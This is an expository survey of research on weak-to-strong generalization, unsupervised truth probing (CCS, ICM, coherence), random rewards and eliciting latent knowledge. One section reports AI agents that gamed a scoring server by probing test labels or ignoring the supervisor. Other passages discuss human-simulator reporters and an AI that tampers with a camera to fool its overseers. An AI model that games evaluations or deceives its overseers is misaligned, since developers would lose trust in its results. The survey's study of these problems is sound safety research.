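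In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) study yes/no and multiple-choice labels and use similar examples to explain why a student disagrees with some of its supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor mislabels one film review as negative but labels most paraphrases of it correctly. A student that gives similar answers to similar texts can't copy that mistake without also getting many of the paraphrases wrong, so it fits the supervisor's labels best by correcting the mistake.

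The student's representations determine which texts count as similar. In one example, the supervisor consists of two rules, which label a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce these rules exactly and learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word. A linear probe on a pretrained language model's activations does better than the rules on the reviews they cover, and reasonably well on the rest.

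This explanation requires that wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours. The grader who takes 91 for a prime number probably makes the same mistake with 51, 57 and 87, and with every rewording of the question. The neighbouring labels then share the mistake, so a student can copy it without conflict.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) object in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that Lang and colleagues attribute the correction entirely to the student's failure to fit wrong labels. A large network can fit every wrong label in its training data and still answer new questions correctly, if it fits the errors with minor features that hardly affect anything else. In Xue and colleagues' analysis, a mistake is harmful when the supervisor makes it because it lacks some feature and the student can reproduce it with its own main features. They used this analysis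 to develop a measure that needs no labels, and it tracked trends in weak-to-strong performance in tests that included 52 language models.

The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) compare two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether most of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent. They also prove that, in general, a developer can't determine which case applies from any amount of unlabelled data, but can with a limited number of correct labels. That number doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation. Their results cover students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as a model with only its last layer trained, but not full fine-tuning.

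### Learning a direction inside a known subspace

All of these theories except Lang and colleagues' treat the student's representations as fixed, but Burns and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning the whole network. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student that learns new features from weak labels. They represent each input as a long list of numbers and each task as a direction in the space of these lists. The student has learned from pretraining a small subspace that contains the right direction for each task, but not the direction itself. The weak supervisor has learned an approximate direction for one task.

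The student can provably find the direction from a number of examples that grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace. If s is 100, this is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, whether each input consists of ten thousand numbers or a million. Pretraining leaves fewer directions to search, so the student can learn from few examples in this setting even though the labels come from a weak model.

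Their result does less to settle whether the student surpasses its supervisor, because the accuracy it guarantees for the student's direction is limited by the errors in the supervisor's direction. The student's clear advantage over the supervisor is its knowledge of other tasks, and Awano and Suzuki prove that training on the weak labels can leave that knowledge intact. In the same setting, ordinary fine-tuning on inputs from the whole space damages the features for similar tasks. Their proof requires that nearly all the training inputs come from the right subspace, and that the network already has separate groups of units for separate tasks. The supporting experiments used only artificial data.

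### Unlimited labels

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that weak training is not statistically consistent, meaning that it need not reach the truth even with unlimited data. In their model, a pretrained network's answers are a mixture over hidden concepts, much as in Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning, and the new task requires different weights on those concepts. The developer has only the network's original answers, which weight the concepts wrongly, and the supervisor's labels, which contain errors. Because both sources are biased, training on any combination of them generally leaves some error that more data can't remove.

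Putting weak examples in the prompt and asking the strong model for better labels has the same defect. Somerstep and colleagues construct a procedure that converges on the truth by working out how the supervisor's errors distort each concept, but they describe it as idealized and perhaps impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on weak models' solutions to the GSM8K maths problems, and its mathematical ability did not improve.

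This doesn't contradict Charikar and colleagues, because a student can improve on its supervisor and still fall short of the truth, as nearly all the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments did. The two analyses also make different assumptions about which errors the student can express, and it is hard to tell in advance which analysis fits a given task.

Demski (2025), in the post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues that in the limit of a very strong student and unlimited labels, the student must end up imitating its supervisor, errors included. Demski compares an ordinary student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. The reader considers only grammatical sentences, can't predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. But a sufficiently powerful reader would eventually learn to predict the typos too.

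A student may need to be much stronger than its supervisor to imitate it exactly. Demski compares this to game emulators, programs that reproduce an old games console on a newer computer. Emulators need far more computing power than the console had, because imitating a machine exactly is harder than doing the same job. So the trend towards less imitation in larger students could eventually reverse, though Burns and colleagues did not see a reversal in the models they tested.

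Demski proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels on the student. In the worked case above, suppose each new label counts for less than the one before, and together they never count for more than 100 full labels. Truth's head start of 100 nats then shrinks by at most 49, however many labels the developer collects. Giving every label the same reduced weight would only delay imitation. The limit is hard to choose because it has to be high enough for the student to learn what the task is and low enough to preserve the student's better judgment, and the developer doesn't know how large truth's head start is. Demski presents the idea as a mathematical target rather than a finished method.

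### Methods found by AI agents

In April 2026, AI agents working at Anthropic found training methods that recovered almost the whole gap in one setting. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a Qwen model with half a billion weights to supervise one with 4 billion in predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, essentially the reward-modelling task that had produced the worst results in 2023. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days on the problem, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

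The agents had no direct access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get the PGR back. The correct labels therefore guided the choice of method, which wouldn't be possible for a task that nobody can grade. Some agents also exploited the set-up. One worked out the labels of individual test questions by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose. In the maths task, another noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. The researchers disqualified the entries in which they found such exploits.

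Transfer to other tasks is a fairer test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method from the chat data had a PGR of 0.94 for judging maths solutions and 0.47 for judging code. The code result is still about twice the best result from the human-tuned methods. Another of the agents' methods reached 0.75 in maths but did worse than the weak supervisor in code. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's reliance on the student's untrained judgments, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

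Several of the methods resemble the theories above. One kept only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fitted the student's representations, for instance because examples that the student represents as similar had the same label. This method had a PGR of 0.75 and is close to Lang and colleagues' idea of correctly labelled neighbours. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to decide which weak labels to trust. Contrast-consistent search looks for a truth direction in the activations without using any labels.

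A third method, with a PGR of 0.78, applies EleutherAI's Bayesian reading almost literally. It has the untrained student pick the better of two responses, using several prompts and both orders, and treats the result as a prior. It then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method then repeats the calculation with the improved student.

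Wen and colleagues tried this third method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which responses people find helpful. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they failed to elicit these preferences properly, since they only asked for a one-letter choice between A and B. Letting the model reason before choosing might have produced a stronger signal, but they did not test this.

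### People as supervisors

Burns and colleagues describe two differences that make it risky to apply these results to people who supervise models more capable than themselves. They expect both differences to make their results look too good.

The first is that a language model can probably imitate a person more easily than a small network. Pretraining trains a model to predict what people write, including their mistakes and misconceptions, but the students in these experiments had no similar training in predicting their supervisors' outputs. In the terms of the worked case, "answer as this small network would" may take thousands of bits to specify, while "answer as a typical person would" may take only a few. A strong model trained on human labels could then become a human simulator, which answers as its supervisors would even when it could answer correctly. Demski notes that the same problem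 would arise between models if the student's pretraining data contained a lot of the supervisor's text.

The second difference is that the students had probably seen the tasks done well. Simple science questions and their answers are all over the internet, so a model can learn from pretraining what a correct answer looks like. Nobody has written down the judgments that only a superhuman model could make. A model might learn to make them in other ways, such as through reinforcement learning, but weak labels might not bring out that knowledge as easily as knowledge learned from pretraining.

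Burns and colleagues made a first attempt to remove this second difference by using image models. Their supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that got 56.6% of the test pictures right. The student was a linear probe on DINO, a network pretrained on unlabeled pictures. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, a PGR of about 0.42. DINO had never seen the class names, so examples of correct labelling in pretraining can't explain the gain. But people easily recognize the kinds of object in these classes, and distinguishing them from pictures alone is probably much easier than acquiring knowledge that no person has.

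## Can a model be steered without any correct labels?

Weak-to-strong training still needs a supervisor whose labels are right more often than not, and nobody can supply such labels for questions that no person can answer. Some researchers therefore try to do without labels and look inside the model for what it already represents as true.

### A short list of truth-like features

Collin Burns, who later led the weak-to-strong experiments, gave the plainest statement of the small-space idea in 2022. A feature here is a quantity that researchers can read from a model's activations. It is truth-like if it behaves as a judgment of truth should, for instance by never endorsing both a statement and its negation. Burns had three hypotheses about future language models that know more than people do:

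1. The model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. It helps to track whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it, but there is little use in tracking what Bill Gates would think of it unless the prompt asks.
2. Researchers can find all of these features and list them.
3. One feature on the list is whether the statement is actually true, so it takes only a few more bits of information to pick out the model's beliefs.

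Burns expected that one to three more bits of information would be needed to choose the right candidate, and thought that even needing ten, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would make little difference. If the only candidates are "what a person would say" and "what the model believes", one bit is enough, and it doesn't have to come from a label. The two can be told apart on questions too hard for any person, where the first feature should be near 50/50 and the second should give a confident answer.

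### Contrast-consistent search

The method behind these hypotheses is contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. In the grader example, the developer would throw away the grader's marks and take these steps:

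1. Write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the pretrained model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version. Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the activations into a probability that the answer given is true. Call this p₊ for the "Yes" version and p₋ for the "No" version.

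The probe's training minimizes the average over all questions of

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small only if the probe gives at least one of the answers a low probability. If the question is whether 91 is prime, a probe with p₊ = 0.1 and p₋ = 0.9 has a loss of 0.01. If both are 0.5, the first term is still zero, but the second brings the loss to 0.25. If both are 0.9, the loss is 1.45.

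After training, the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋ gives the probability of either "yes" or "no". The loss doesn't determine which, because a probe that reverses every answer is just as consistent. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct labels and reported the better one, so they still used one bit of information from the labels. They also sketched a way to choose the reading without labels, using statements joined by "and".

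Averaged over five models and ten data sets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage more wrong answers. This did not work on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so CCS must have picked up something other than the answer the model was about to give.

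It is less clear that what CCS finds is the truth. All three rules from the grader example have a loss of exactly zero. "Give the true answer" sets p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 for the question about 91, while "give the grader's answer" sets p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0. "Prefer the longer answer" also picks exactly one answer to every question. CCS no longer rewards the grader's mistakes, but its loss does not favour the truth over the grader's opinion.

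### The reply from Google DeepMind

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every possible way of sorting questions into yes and no also gives zero loss. Let h(q) be 1 for yes and 0 for no under any such classification, and set p₊ = h(q) and p₋ = 1 − h(q). The first term of the loss is then [h(q) − h(q)]², which is zero, and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. In a second theorem, they proved that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be turned into another that has the same loss and produces any chosen classification.

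These theorems prove that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove a *linear* probe can express them or that training would find them. Which probe training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations, so they ran experiments to find out.

Researchers gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Both versions of a question contain the same added word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would have a high loss. A consistent probe has to combine the word with the answer, for example by labeling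 "positive" as true after "Banana" and "negative" as true after "Shed". This combination was evidently easy to find in the activations.

Nobody would add such words to a real data set, but opinions are common in real text. When the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of each film, the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the proposed answer, without representing her beliefs.

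In a subtler version, the prompt implied Alice's opinion on the question being asked without stating it. It showed her sorting texts by topic, correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies while staying accurate on everything else. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so chance determined whether a developer got a probe that was accurate about companies or one that repeated Alice's error.

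Consistency also contributed little to the accuracy of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which they vary most. Neither of these standard methods uses consistency, but both did well on Chinchilla and varied less between runs than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also cite an earlier calculation, based on Burns and colleagues' results, in which PCA was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. Most of the accuracy seems to come from pairing each question with its two answers, which makes truth a prominent difference between the activations as long as nothing else is more prominent.

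Their objection to the short list of truth-like features is a conjecture. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, so a capable model might represent a great many sets of beliefs. Each could be about as consistent as the model's own, in which case stricter consistency checks wouldn't remove them.

Choosing among even a million candidates takes only 20 bits, so a long list would not be a problem in itself. But those bits have to come from questions on which the candidates disagree, and the important disagreements may be on questions nobody knows the answer to. Burns's test with very hard questions would rule out a simulated layperson, who should be unsure of the answers, but not a simulated expert who is confident and wrong.

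### Labels that predict one another

CCS checks one question at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for labels that fit together across many questions. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the labels with the highest score on

score = α × (sum of log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

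The probabilities come from the pretrained model, with the other labelled examples in its prompt, and α sets the relative weight of the two parts. If the questions about Canberra, spiders and sound all have correct labels, the model will probably give a high probability to a correct label on the question about 91 too. Labels that follow no rule the model recognizes are harder to predict and score lower. Labelling everything true would also make the labels easy to predict, so contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same sum, lower the score.

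Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, choose the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
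5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking examples that already have labels.

Steps 4 and 5 mean the search can recover from a bad start. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately. After the search, the developer fine-tunes the model on the final labels.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on judging solutions to GSM8K maths problems, answers to TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions), and which of two responses from the Alpaca data set is more helpful and harmless. They used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights for maths and one with 70 billion for the other two tasks.

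| Task | Fine-tuned on outside labels | Fine-tuned on ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The model is much better than people at telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. People got 60% right, while the model got about 80%, whether it had correct labels or ICM labels.

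The ICM labels contained mistakes, but random mistakes at the same rate did more damage. Wen and colleagues suspect that the ICM labels agree better with the model's understanding of the task. This may also be a weakness, since the model would most easily learn mistakes that fit its understanding.

One test designed to show where ICM fails used an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The model was asked which of two poems was better without being told about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. This failure was inevitable, because consistency cannot reveal an arbitrary preference that the developer never communicated.

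Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model from Claude Sonnet 4, and used that to train a chatbot. Another of Anthropic's reward models rated the chatbot about as highly on average as one trained with good human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. The unsupervised reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels, though more accurate than one trained on 512.

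### How much does the search contribute?

Much simpler methods do nearly as well on these tasks. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put examples with random labels in the prompt. That alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. Min and colleagues found much the same effect in 2022.

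Shrivastava and colleagues then tried bootstrapping, in which the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next, and removed contradictions between rounds. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Matching a couple of thousand correct labels is therefore not very hard on these data sets. With about 30,000 training examples, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten points, but the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Presumably the larger set of correct labels taught the model something new that its own answers couldn't.

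Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. The consistency check required two answers to the same question to have the same label if both were right or both were wrong, and identifying those pairs requires the correct labels. If the model correctly labels one false answer, the check can then correct its low-confidence labels on other answers to that question. The method behind the 90.9% result therefore used some information from the correct labels.

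They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. A developer could use correct labels to tell when to stop, but one who needs ICM doesn't have them.

### Coherence as a short description

There is no obvious reason why answers that fit together should be true. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain the connection with the same mathematics that explains why a good prior reduces the number of examples needed. They treat a complete set of answers, one for each question, as a single hypothesis and define its coherence as

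coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the answers and the probabilities come from the model. Without the minus sign, this is the number of bits needed to write down all the answers in a code based on the model's predictions. Coherent answers have a short description. ICM's score is closely related, but it predicts each answer from all the others and not just from those before it.

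Suppose the developer also has N correct labels, and let B be the number of bits that a set of answers takes. Qiu and colleagues choose the set that maximizes

(share of the N labels it matches) − √((2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

The second part is a penalty on long descriptions, and δ is again the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. If the *correct* answers take B* bits, the chosen set has an accuracy of at least

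1 − √((4B* + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this guarantees about 80% accuracy if the correct answers take 100 bits to encode, but only 37% if they take 1,000. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the model predicts the correct answers.

In their main theorem, Qiu and colleagues prove that the best guarantee of this kind comes from the prior closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the distribution that the correct answers come from. This divergence is the average number of extra bits needed when using a code designed for the wrong distribution. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation because it has learned from the largest available sample, but this is a practical judgment and not part of the proof. Pretraining text also contains many popular errors, and if those errors fit together well, they can have a short description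 too.

The theory also depends on several assumptions:

- The order of the questions must not affect the total probability. Real language models satisfy this only approximately.
- The main theorem requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the length of the description. If the answers take 100 bits, δ has to be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the result concerns almost unimaginably bad luck and may reveal little about typical cases.
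- The proofs assume some correct labels. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that coherence alone can replace them, because the model has already absorbed a great many correct answers in pretraining, but they support this only with a heuristic argument.

They also say that the penalty with the best guarantee may not perform best, and they haven't compared coherence with other penalties.

One of the paper's examples shows that the most coherent answers aren't always the most accurate, even with a perfect prior. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split equally among four combinations, with mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, at 30% compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. But 35% of people put mustard on burgers and 35% put ketchup on fries, so answering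 mustard and ketchup would get more individual answers right on average.

In a small experiment, Qiu and colleagues had a Llama model with a billion weights repeatedly revise its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, using its other answers as examples. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to an average peak of 45.9% about halfway through the 40 rounds, then fell to 35.6% by the end, so pushing coherence past the peak made the answers worse. On problems outside the set, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

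Another of their tests is more encouraging for supervision. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard maths problems, as well as deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A judge model with only 0.6 billion weights rated the deceptive solutions as more plausible when it scored each one separately. When it scored groups of about five solutions on related topics by how well they predicted one another, the honest ones scored higher. A liar has to avoid facts that would expose the lie, and this may make the lie harder to reconcile with related material. It is not yet known whether the method would work on deception that nobody had asked for.

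### Tests under less favourable conditions

Most of these experiments used convenient data sets, in which truth was the most prominent feature, about half the statements were true, and every question had an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed each of these conveniences in turn. They tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapping, among other methods. They did not run ICM, which takes a lot of compute, and used bootstrapping instead because the two methods had produced labels of similar accuracy.

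**Prominent features other than truth.** When the prompt for a GSM8K problem said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The size of the drop apparently depended on how salient the distraction was to the model.

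Canavan and colleagues tested methods on political statements without adding an artificial distraction. They asked which statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. In a similar test on online comments, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when prompted to detect sexual explicitness. A clear written instruction was not enough to make most of these methods use a less salient concept.

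**Unbalanced data.** Someone looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, then had them rank safe sequences above malicious ones. None of the unsupervised methods ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one more than 75% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Performance was already low with balanced data, which their later summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes partly to salient features such as answer length, like the length rule in the grader example.

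Imbalance wasn't always harmful. On GSM8K, CCS did as well or better when every solution in the training data was wrong, but considerably worse when every solution was right. The first result is puzzling. If every proposed solution is wrong, "Yes" is always the false answer, so the step that removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" should also remove the difference between true and false.

Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer, so a good method should give them a truth score near the middle. All the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. Bootstrapping ended up marking every liberal opinion as correct, so its answers were consistent with one another but followed political leaning rather than truth.

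Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, since at least one might track the truth. One ensemble combined up to 256 PCA directions, weighting each by whether it agreed with the majority or by how well it did on an easy labelled task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. Ensembles of this kind were the only methods that tracked factual correctness more than political leaning. But they failed on the online comments, and no ensemble was reliable across the tests.

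Labels from an easy task helped more in some cases. A probe trained only on comparing numbers ranked safe commands above malicious ones 87% of the time with the larger Llama model, but 67% with the smaller one. Training a probe on both the easy labels and the CCS loss didn't reliably fix the problems either. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing distracting features by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately, but this wasn't a reliable fix either.

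Some of these tests are artificial, particularly the mixture of arithmetic and politics, and fine-tuning might have done better than the probes and prompts used. Still, the failures came from features that are common in real text. Such failures would also be hard to notice, because anyone who can check the answers has little need for an unsupervised method.

### Random and wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning can improve a model even when the rewards don't depend on correctness. Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model's solutions to maths problems at random, so wrong solutions were as likely to be rewarded as right ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that models in this family also improved substantially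 when rewarded for format alone, and even when rewarded for incorrect answers.

Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a maths contest more recent than the model. Most of the effect must therefore come from something about Qwen and the older tests. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations.

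Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the probability of each word. Without clipping, the effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, since each reward is as likely to strengthen a solution as to weaken it. Clipping can make the updates favour what the model already tends to write. Qwen often reasons about maths problems in computer code, which seems to work well for it, so strengthening this habit would raise its score.

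A second explanation is that the MATH500 questions had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them when given the first part of each. On a test that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that training with meaningless rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. If so, the training still draws on pretraining, but it brings out memorized answers rather than mathematical ability.

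The third explanation is that the gains depend on how strong the model is to begin with. The studies behind it found that the bias from clipping was too small to act as a useful signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy, or how varied the model's outputs are. It also notes that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to prompt wording. At least one of the experiments left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, which can considerably change the score before training. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from training making up for an unsuitable prompt, much as rewarding format alone produced most of the gain in Wang and colleagues' one-problem experiments.

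The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so they don't settle which explanation is right, but all three attribute the improvement to the model itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that random rewards carry no information about correctness, then uses them to test what a model can already do. Early pretraining snapshots barely improved with either correct or random rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but still not much with random ones. Some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy, but only in mid-training, a stage after general pretraining. A model seems to go through a long period in which it has the knowledge for a task but still needs correct feedback to use it well.

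## What decides between generalizations that fit the training data equally well?

Several rules can fit the same correct labels. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to name dog breeds, and every husky in the training pictures is standing on snow. A rule about big, fluffy, wolf-like dogs fits all the labels. So does a rule that labels a picture "husky" whenever its bottom half is mostly white. Barnes uses this example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* and thinks that the design of a neural network probably doesn't favour the sensible rule. The classifier may then misclassify a husky on grass. Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data don't determine which rule the learner should adopt.

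### When more data doesn't help

Whether more pictures would help depends on how often the two rules disagree. If they disagree on a share q of inputs, the probability that n independent random examples all fail to separate them is

(1 − q)^n

| Share of inputs on which the rules disagree | 10 examples all fail | 100 examples all fail | 500 examples all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
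| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0 | always | always | always |

If every husky in the source is on snow and no other dog is, a model can label every picture correctly by detecting either huskies or snow. A million more pictures from that source would not distinguish between these two rules, but a single picture of a husky on grass, labeled as a husky, would.

The value of q depends on where the examples come from. Two rules can agree on every picture from a ski resort and disagree on half the pictures from a city park. High scores on the training pictures and on test pictures from the same resort don't reveal this difference, because both rules get those pictures right. A developer who suspects the snow rule can check with a picture of a husky on grass. The problem is much harder when nobody can label the example that would distinguish the rules.

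### Reporting knowledge or imitating a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. Its predictor takes a plan and predicts what the security camera will show. The AI then looks for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, but people watching the video would see nothing wrong.

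The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. At least two reporters would get a perfect score:

- **The direct translator** finds out from the predictor's internal model what happened to the diamond, and puts it in human terms.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that as its answer.

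People judge the training situations correctly, so the two reporters always agree and q is zero. They disagree only when a plan fools people, which is when the developer most needs the truth and can't supply a label. If people make mistakes in the training data, the labels favour the simulator, as the grader's mark on 91 did.

One way to raise q is to have one person secretly tamper with the vault and label the result, while another only watches. A reporter that simulates the watcher will get some answers wrong, but one that simulates an ideally careful watcher, who checks for every trick a person could think of, may still get them all right. Christiano and colleagues also consider AI assistants that teach people more about the world, so that the simulator again has to imitate a better-informed person. This would be enough only if people could learn everything the predictor has learned, and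 they see no guarantee that this is possible with reasonable resources.

When both reporters score equally well in training, the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. The translator seems simpler, because it only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor, whereas the simulator needs a model of how people think. That advantage shrinks as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. If the predictor represents the room as individual atoms, the instructions for finding a diamond among them could be longer than a model of a person.

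The translator may also need less computation, because the predictor has already inferred what happened. But if the predictor is very large, extracting the answer from it could take more computation than simulating a person's fairly limited reasoning.

Another idea is to reward reporters that can answer early in the predictor's calculation. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, while the simulator has to wait for the video. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to this as well. Suppose a robber disables the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor may then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the robber takes it. A reporter that answers as soon as either result is available will sometimes report "safe" when the diamond is gone.

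These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they find one conceivable situation in which it fails, without estimating how likely that situation is. They still find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce the translator. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

In language models, pretraining on human text probably makes the simulator easier to learn, as Burns and colleagues warned. But it also supplies many human concepts, which should make the translator simpler. It is hard to tell from theory alone which gains more.

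### What reward models learned in 2023

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested which rules language models pick up in practice. They used reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. They fine-tuned each model on one set of examples, the source, and tested it on a different set, the target. They built 69 of these pairs, and their main model was a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion weights.

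Most of the pairs were what Clymer and colleagues call extreme shifts, which changed the material a great deal, for example from Python programming to American history, from English to Spanish or from easy puzzles to hard ones. The others were probing shifts, which they designed so that a particular wrong rule would give wrong answers. A wrong rule can easily go undetected in an extreme shift if it happens to give the same answers as the right one on the new material.

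They measured success with

elicitation = (target accuracy after training on the source) / (target accuracy after training on the target)

Dividing by the second figure adjusts for the model's ability. A model that knows little Spanish shouldn't count as having learned the wrong rule just because it does badly in Spanish. Guessing between two responses is right half the time, so an elicitation of about 50% means the model learned almost nothing useful for the target.

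After training on Python problems, the model judged answers to history questions with 84% accuracy, which corresponds to an elicitation of 87%. Elicitation averaged about 85% on extreme shifts but only 53% on probing shifts.

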